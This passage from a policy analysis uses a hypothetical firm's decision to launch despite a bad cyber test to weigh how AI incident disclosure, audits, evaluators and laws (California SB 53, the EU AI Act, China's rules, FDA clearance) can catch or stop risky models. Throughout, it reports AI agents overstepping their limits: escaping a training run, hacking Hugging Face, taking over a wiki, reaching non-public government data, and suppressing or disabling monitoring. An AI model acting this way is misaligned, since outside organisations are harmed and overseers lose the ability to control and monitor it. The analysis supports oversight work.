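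An episode on a dormant German wiki took longer to become public. OpenAI's agents began posting there on 24 May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site on 21 June, and that the posting stopped a day later. The public learned of the episode on 4 September, 75 days after the first of those visits, when outside researchers published their findings. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed it.

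According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California says in its complaint that OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. OpenAI did not discover the access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, until August, and gave notice of it in September.

There are two kinds of delay. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about two months to find out what had happened. In the wiki case, people at the company apparently knew by late June and did not tell the public. Fennmark's situation is closer to the wiki case, since its management already has the score. It would also be harder to uncover than any of these incidents, because Fennmark's test left traces only on its own computers. The agents left traces on other organisations' computers, where the owners could find them.

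### What a company tells the public

People can learn different things through different channels, depending on how the company uses the model.

| Channel | Public release | Silently changed version | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's disclosures | Whatever it must or chooses to publish | Only changes it announces | Very little |
| Mandatory incident reports | Serious harm after the launch | Harm, if someone traces it to the change | Serious incidents that the company notices |
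| Employees | The score, the rule and who knew | The change and the reason for it | How colleagues use the model |
| Auditors | Internal records, usually months later | Version records, if complete | Records within the scope of the audit |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal evidence within the agreed scope | The change, if the scope covers the final product | More than other outsiders, within the same limits |
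| Government testers | The version submitted, and later the product on sale | A difference, if they test again | Only what the company shows them |
| Outside researchers | The product's behaviour | A change in behaviour, without the reason | Traces on other people's systems |
| The press | What sources and documents reveal | The same | The same |

Companies have recently started to disclose more. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out what it will disclose in future. Researchers report a case to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI also promises to publish some cases before it has fixed them, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The same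 article says several of the six cases were discovered between 25 May and 9 August, so the public heard of them 38 to 114 days later. The oldest case dates from October 2025. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months afterwards, The Indian Express notes.

OpenAI's framework would not cover a case like Fennmark's, even if Fennmark adopted it, because it concerns models that act against their developer's intentions. Fennmark's model attacked a simulated network at the testers' request, and the questionable conduct was management's.

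A voluntary scheme may also leave out most of what the company knows. By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told the state's investigators of more than 80, according to the complaint quoted in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, some of the unpublished ones may have been trivial, and no court has tested the allegations. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the larger number also exceeds what outside researchers had found. OpenAI gave that number to the California Attorney General's Office, which has the power to demand documents. The office had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General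 Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

### What a company must report to governments

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which helps explain why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law's disclosure rules.

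Launching a model despite an adverse test result isn't an incident under this definition. Fennmark would have nothing to report until somebody suffered serious harm. The report could then start an investigation, but investigators would have to work back from the harm to the decision to launch, too late to affect it.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that reports were arriving but did not give the Commission a full picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. On 6 November, the Commission had asked OpenAI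 and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, which incidents had happened in Europe and what the companies had since changed (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

Virkkunen was describing two problems that need different remedies. A regulator can punish a company for concealing an incident, but no penalty can make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed, so the regulator has to require better monitoring or look for itself. An open letter to European leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, argues for the latter. According to the letter, the most demanding European duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and the Union should be able to verify claims about evaluation results.

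### Models used only inside the company

Internal deployment is the hardest form to observe. Suppose Fennmark cancels the launch but lets its own engineers use the model every day, with access to the company's code and servers. Neither Fennmark's cyber clause nor SB 53's duty to publish a transparency report applies to this internal use. No customer can test the model, and outside researchers may not know it exists.

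SB 53 does give the state some information about such use. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't request them. The reporting requirement itself doesn't require the office to check the companies' conclusions about their own risks.

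OpenAI's experience suggests that even the company's conclusion may rest on incomplete information. According to the complaint cited in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Detecting a problem also doesn't guarantee a quick response. On 20 September, OpenAI detected an agent's escape during a training run within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened, according to IBTimes UK, which also cites the complaint.

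### Employees

Fennmark's staff know the evaluation score, and some know who else knew it. Under SB 53, a developer may not forbid certain employees to disclose such information to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

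These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who ran Fennmark's test would probably qualify, but a salesperson who saw the score in a shared chat would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The board's amendment on day nine would weaken the engineer's position. While version 4 applies, the engineer can point to a planned breach of the company's own rule. Under version 5, the engineer has to argue that the launch itself creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which is much harder to defend if the employer retaliates.

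The European Union's general whistleblower rules also apply to breaches of its AI Act and cover contractors, but they would probably give little protection to an engineer whom Fennmark dismisses in California.

Legal protection matters less if employees don't trust it. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but either way, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have a reason to say less.

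### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor can establish all four facts if the company kept good records and hands them over. Timing is the main weakness, as with the yearly audits in Illinois. Auditors who work by invitation also depend on good relations with the companies, as METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR offered the participating companies a "silent exit option", set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions, and removed some supporting details without telling readers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the power dynamic between evaluators and developers as lopsided in the absence of uniform rules.

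Embedded evaluators work inside the company over a longer period. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to give such evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match him. Two months later, the terms each company had agreed differed considerably. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic, and on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* for OpenAI.

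| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether it would notice | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six people for four months, limited to agreed models, periods and questions | Six weeks with selected models, tests and safety documents |
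| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about internal-only models |
| Power to delay or stop a release | None | None | None |

METR's terms at Anthropic come close to what Amodei promised, but they do not give it access to customer data, the model's architecture or legally privileged information. In a case like Fennmark's, if lawyers took part in the discussions before the launch, the company might claim privilege over some of the best evidence of what the chief executive knew.

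Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. Reuters describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting company Accenture is also an embedded evaluator, although Anthropic will pay for its work and the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

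OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they break Altman's promise, because they are short pilots that give limited access to staff and none to internal chat. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which is what an outsider would need to know in Fennmark's case.

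The rules on interviews make that question harder. Apollo may speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and it can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which would alert readers but would not prove that an executive had seen a result.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. If it goes ahead with adequate access, it will address the problem of disregarded results more directly than any current pilot. Even then, an evaluator in Transluce's position at Fennmark could learn of the six successes in ten, warn the board and perhaps publish a report, and the chief executive could still launch on schedule.

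### Government testers

Government testers have expertise that few other outsiders can match, but they may not see the version that customers get. Before the release of GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the Institute could not properly verify the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A developer could also deliberately submit a well-protected version for testing and sell a less protected one.

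Testing a system again after launch would narrow the monitoring gap. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later examined the released system, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). These partnerships are voluntary, however, and a government tester who finds a dangerous capability still has to show that the company had found it first to establish that it disregarded the result.

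### Outside researchers and the press

The wiki investigation shows how much outsiders can find without access to a company. The researchers were able to find roughly 17,000 posts and rebuild deleted pages because the agents had written on a public website that kept its edit history. After Fennmark's launch, researchers could repeat its test or compare its transparency report with its framework, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. They could also run the same test every month and notice if the model's behaviour changed, but they might not know whether the developer had repaired the model, weakened it or only adjusted the filter.

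The researchers' findings could not establish what OpenAI's management had known. Reuters reported that company officials knew about the wiki episode and chose not to disclose it. In *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters gives OpenAI's explanation that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The article adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public.

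A reporter investigating Fennmark would also have to find out who knew the score before day ten. That would probably take a source inside the company, and SB 53's protection for employees does not cover disclosures to a newspaper.

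## The European Union's powers over a provider that goes ahead

Fennmark also has customers in Europe, where the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can order a company to take a model off the market. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the Commission this power, which the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois lack under their framework laws. The Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them followed a year later. According to the Commission's guidance, the rules cover any provider that places such a model on the Union's market, so they apply to Fennmark even though it is based in California.

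### What Article 55 requires

The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities, and Fennmark used over ten times that amount. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from developing, releasing or using it. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and give the model and its hardware adequate cybersecurity.

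A bad evaluation result does not itself breach any of these duties. Fennmark met the first when it ran the test and recorded six successes in ten. If it finishes the filter and the identity check before launching, it will probably have met the second too. Releasing the model without adequate mitigation would be a breach, and the test result would be evidence of it. The result would show that the risk existed and, with supporting emails, that management knew about it. Skipping the test to avoid creating that evidence would also be a breach.

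Fennmark also cannot lawfully keep the score from the regulator. *Article 53* in the European Commission's edition of the Act requires a provider to keep technical documentation that includes its evaluation results and to give it to the AI Office on request.

### The Code of Practice and its rule on unacceptable risk

Article 55 leaves open how much mitigation is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it a more definite rule. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory must state in its framework how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, using measurable tiers and a safety margin. It may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, or can foresee that it soon won't, then before proceeding it must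 hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

This is a firm rule about release, but the signatory decides whether its own model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives the signatory's framework and a report on each model, so at least one outside body sees the reasoning, but the signatory doesn't need the office's approval to launch.

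Suppose Fennmark has signed the Code and included its three-in-ten clause in the framework it sends to the Commission. Launching on day ten with the leaky filter would break the Code unless management stated in writing that it found the risk acceptable. Raising the threshold to seven in ten on day nine would make that statement easier to write. But the change would help the board less than it would under SB 53, because Article 55 requires Fennmark to mitigate the risk, not merely follow its own framework. The Commission can argue that raising the threshold the day before launch does not mitigate the risk.

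Signing the Code changes a company's legal position only modestly. Under Article 55, a signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the Union publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only a company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. A provider that neither signs the Code nor follows a standard has the same duties, but it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". If Fennmark hadn't signed, the Code's explicit rule against proceeding would not bind it, but it would have to explain how a filter that lets attack requests through counts as mitigation.

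The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Code only if it shows that the same conduct fell short of Article 55. It does consider whether a provider has signed the Code when it sets the amount of a fine. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site.

### From a question to a withdrawal

The European Commission's powers range from asking questions to imposing fines. The table is based on *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act, as consolidated in July 2026, and on the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

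| Power | Precondition | Safeguard for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Request for documents or information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the material to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office has consulted the AI Board, and either the information it has is insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk | The provider can object that an outside expert is not independent |
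| Request for mitigation (Article 93) | The Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk | The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission may accept and make binding |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | A hearing beforehand, except in urgent cases |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent infringement, or failure to comply with an earlier step | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply, access to the file, review by the Court of Justice |

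The AI Board represents the member states. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the first four steps, but it can skip this if time is short.

An information request would do much to expose Fennmark's result, if the AI Office knew to ask. Fennmark could have its lawyers send the answer, but the company would still be responsible if they left out the six successes. The Office could hear about a problem in several ways before making a request. A scientific panel of independent experts can issue a formal alert about a model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* points out that businesses that build on a model can lodge complaints against its provider. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office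 has also opened a tool for whistleblowers.

When the Commission evaluates a model itself, it can demand far more than the embedded evaluators at OpenAI have obtained. Under its procedural rules, it can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. These powers would make it harder for a company to tune the model to the test or present a safer version than the one it sells. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the provider, or with another provider, during at least the previous twelve months. Accenture would have trouble qualifying to test Anthropic's models because the two companies have business ties.

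The right to a hearing before a withdrawal comes from Article 94. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, that provision applies Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on product checks to providers of general-purpose models. Article 18 gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

The company has the most rights when the Commission wants to fine it. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and every document they mention, with business secrets redacted. The company's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the rest of the evidence unredacted, on condition that they don't share it with their client. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

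The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Fennmark, which has revenue of $2 billion, the maximum would be $60 million, compared with the $40 million that a two-month delay would cost.

### What the Commission has to prove

Article 93 does not require the Commission to prove an infringement, harm or intent before it asks a company to withdraw a model, so on the wording alone, ordering a withdrawal is easier than imposing a fine.

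The article's first paragraph, however, lets the Commission request measures to comply only with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative. Oddly, it omits Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate. If Fennmark launches with a leaky filter, the Commission has two other options. It can request mitigation, but only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Fennmark's internal result doesn't meet that condition, however damning, so the Commission would have to test the model again. Or it can go directly to restriction, withdrawal or recall, for which the only stated condition is that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

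Read literally, the second route would let the Commission remove a model based on the company's own documents. A court might hesitate to allow this, because withdrawal is the most severe of the measures and would then require less evidence than a request for a better filter. European law also requires measures to be proportionate, so Fennmark could argue that restricting its model to vetted customers would be enough. A careful Commission would evaluate the model first, which need not take long when the provider has already described how to reproduce the attack.

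The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply. That makes the result binding, in the sense used earlier, once the Commission has acted on it. The Act gives the Commission no technical means of switching a model off. Article 101 refers in passing to a "periodic penalty payment", the daily charge that European authorities often use against companies that refuse to comply, but the paragraph that grants the power to penalise providers mentions only fines. A provider willing to pay could therefore keep selling for some time.

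### Ten days are too few for the ordinary procedure

If a Fennmark engineer uses the whistleblower tool on day eight, the AI Office can send an information request at once. It can't complete the remaining steps before the launch, because the ten working days for a hearing alone take two weeks.

Article 5 of the July 2026 procedural rules allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks well founded before a full investigation. In Fennmark's case, the score, the unfinished filter and the launch date would give the Commission a fairly strong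 case.

Fennmark's lawyers would have two answers. One is that the company has not infringed anything on day eight, because it has not yet released the model. That objection depends on whether the Act covers models before release, which lawyers dispute. It would no longer apply once the model is released on day ten, so the interim power looks more dependable for withdrawing a model quickly than for preventing its launch.

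They could also argue that the Commission gave itself this power. Article 101 authorises it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine, and neither that article nor Article 93 mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the rules only settle when it may do so. That reply is reasonable for a model on sale but weaker for an unreleased one.

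### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first use of these powers arose from the summer's containment failures. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about the incidents before disclosing them publicly, and that the Commission might follow up more formally (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The enforcement powers took effect two days later.

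The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler and the 29th according to Mondaq. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that the Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under other parts of the Act, the recipient of a "simple" request need not answer. Article 91, however, obliges a provider of a general-purpose model to supply what the Commission asks for.

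In October, the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office wanted to know, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The same article cites Euronews as reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

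The Commission's questions of 6 November about the incidents also covered reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. The replies arrived on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*).

In December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Press reports had been calling the inquiry an "investigation" since October, but the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, ordered any measure or imposed any fine.

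Virkkunen told ECO in Lisbon that the Commission's first actions are always requests for information and that it can also open investigations. The open letter that Uuk summarises urges the Commission to go on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Donald Trump's complaints that the Union uses its technology laws to target American companies may make the Commission more cautious. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension.

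Starting with questions is sensible when the law is new and the facts are unclear, but the Commission was still at that step when the latest replies arrived, 92 days after the date Mätzler gives for the first requests. OpenAI and Anthropic took 18 days to answer the November questions, which is longer than Fennmark's whole schedule. Fennmark's facts would be simpler, since one score and one launch date are easier to establish than the movements of hundreds of agents. Even so, an official would have to be ready to use the interim power in the first week, and the Commission has shown no sign of working that fast.

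### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious defence if the Commission proceeds. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately excludes research before release from the Act's scope (IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). If a model in testing is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model, Article 55 does not apply to it. Constantin reports that lawyers raised this objection as soon as the inquiry became public.

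A Commission official said, in a statement quoted by Punto Informatico, that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the Union's market, as happened with Hugging Face. This principle has little support in the Act's text, because the exemption ends when a company places a model on the market, and nobody offers an escaped agent to customers. The principle is appealing, since a company can hardly claim that its agent was only doing research while it was inside someone else's servers. But a company would learn whether the law applied to its test, and therefore whether it had a duty to secure the test environment, only after the test had gone wrong.

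Bloomberg's sources described another theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this theory because it requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from a model's *development*, among others, as KultureGeek points out. That word would have little effect if the duty began only at release. Article 52 also suggests that a provider's duties can begin earlier, since it requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold, which can happen during training.

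The companies can reconcile these provisions with the exemption. On their reading, a provider must have dealt with development risks by the time it releases a model, and the Commission can check afterwards. A model that never reaches the market would never come under Article 55, whatever it did in testing. This reading gives every provision some effect and seems the most natural, but it leaves Europe unprotected against the kind of accident that happened in July.

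Two further points favour the Commission. The first is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to refer to deliberate trials, which an accidental escape does not closely resemble. The second and stronger point is that the exemption covers only models not yet on the market. If one of the models that attacked outsiders was already on the market in the Union, its provider had duties under Article 55 even while testing it further. That may be why the Commission asked which models had caused the incidents.

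Whether the Act applies during development determines whether the Commission could intervene in the ten days before Fennmark's launch. If it does, the Commission could find on day eight that Fennmark was failing to mitigate a known risk, and use its interim power before anyone had access to the model. If the Act applies only from release, the Commission could not lawfully issue an order until day ten, after the model had reached its first customers.

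What counts as placing a model on the market matters more if Fennmark cancels the launch and keeps the model for its own engineers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the term covers use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) discusses a provider that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes can escape the rules, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. Fennmark's model does pose systemic risk, so the company could not use that exception. It could still argue that a tool its staff use only in California never entered service in the Union.

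### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. These rules apply to particular uses rather than to a model's general capabilities, as Article 55 does. They also require an earlier check, because the provider must complete a conformity assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, though the provider often carries out the assessment itself. National authorities handle most enforcement, while the AI Office oversees systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Mondaq.

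The Union postponed these duties just before they were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before deployment and notify the authorities of the results, as Uuk reports.

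Being able to break into networks does not make Fennmark's model high-risk in this sense. A European customer that built a recruitment tool on it would have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027, but the assessment would concern how the tool treats applicants. Article 55 would still be the provision that covers the six successful attacks.

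## Permission before release and orders to withdraw

Under the state laws and the European rules, Fennmark can launch unless an authority acts in time. A licensing system instead requires the company to wait for approval, so the model stays off the market if it fails a test, if a test is unfinished, or if an official doesn't respond.

Licensing also moves the burden of proof to the developer, which matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose Fennmark's model had succeeded in two attempts out of ten, against the threshold of three. A model with a true success rate of exactly 30 per cent would succeed at least twice about 85 per cent of the time, so an authority could not show that Fennmark's model was above that rate. It would succeed at most twice about 38 per cent of the time, so Fennmark could not show that its model was below that rate either. The model would therefore go on sale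 if the authority had to prove its case. If Fennmark had to prove its case at 95 per cent confidence, its model would need to have no successes in ten attempts, a result that a model with a 30 per cent success rate would produce only 0.7^10, or about 2.8 per cent, of the time.

The same shift weakens the engineers' objection that the simulated networks were too easy. Under a licensing system, discrediting the test would leave Fennmark with no evidence of safety, so it still couldn't launch.

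### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The final text omits an earlier draft's explicit requirement to do this before launch, but regulators treat it as a condition of launching.

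China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set pass marks in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The provider, or an assessor it hires, draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones, so a model that refuses everything would fail. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

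The provider applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the national office completes the filing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also put questions to the models. According to the Administration, 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

Under the Interim Measures, regulators can suspend a service that refuses to correct a violation, and the Administration can ask other bodies to take technical measures against foreign services. In June 2025 the Administration announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, which also targeted unfiled services.

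This process can block a release, but it mostly tests what a model will say. The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and unreliable answers. None of them covers a model's ability to break into a company network, so Fennmark's model could pass despite succeeding in six out of ten attacks. The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutions that don't offer their service to the public in mainland China, so internal deployment and exports aren't covered.

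### Clearance of AI medical devices

In the United States, medical devices need permission before sale unless they fall into an exempt category, and software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a new type of device automatically falls into the strictest class, which requires full approval. A device avoids this if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, or places it in a lower class. Under the FDA's regulations, a company that claims equivalence may not sell its device until it receives an order from the agency agreeing with the claim.

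IDx-DR shows how a test result can decide whether an AI system is released. In 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first AI system allowed to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. For the study reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) required in advance that the system detect more than 85 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5 per cent of those without it. The trial had 900 participants, and the system achieved 87.2 and 90.7 per cent. Many later devices have been authorised on a claim of equivalence to an existing device, which often requires no clinical trial.

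The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes that lets a company update its software within set limits without applying again. If a device on sale would probably cause death or serious harm, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it immediately. The company gets a hearing within ten days of the order, and the FDA can then require a recall.

These powers depend on what a company sells its product for. Fennmark's model is not a medical device unless Fennmark markets it for a medical purpose. If a customer built a diagnostic tool on it, the FDA would examine how well the tool diagnoses patients, and the six successful attacks would hardly matter. Congress has also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations. A general-purpose model is harder to license than IDx-DR because it has no single intended use for which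 to set a pass mark.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has no licensing law for general-purpose models, but in June 2026 its government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

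People close to the matter said that agencies within the Department of Commerce had tested Fable and approved it for launch, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a reprinted Financial Times report. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had repeatedly told the government about the release date and that the government had not objected. No law required the approval, so it had no legal force.

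On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. In The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, the 90 minutes instead began when the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

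The order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered foreign employees in Anthropic's offices. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

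#### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He described the order as a last resort against a company that put a consumer product ahead of safety (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

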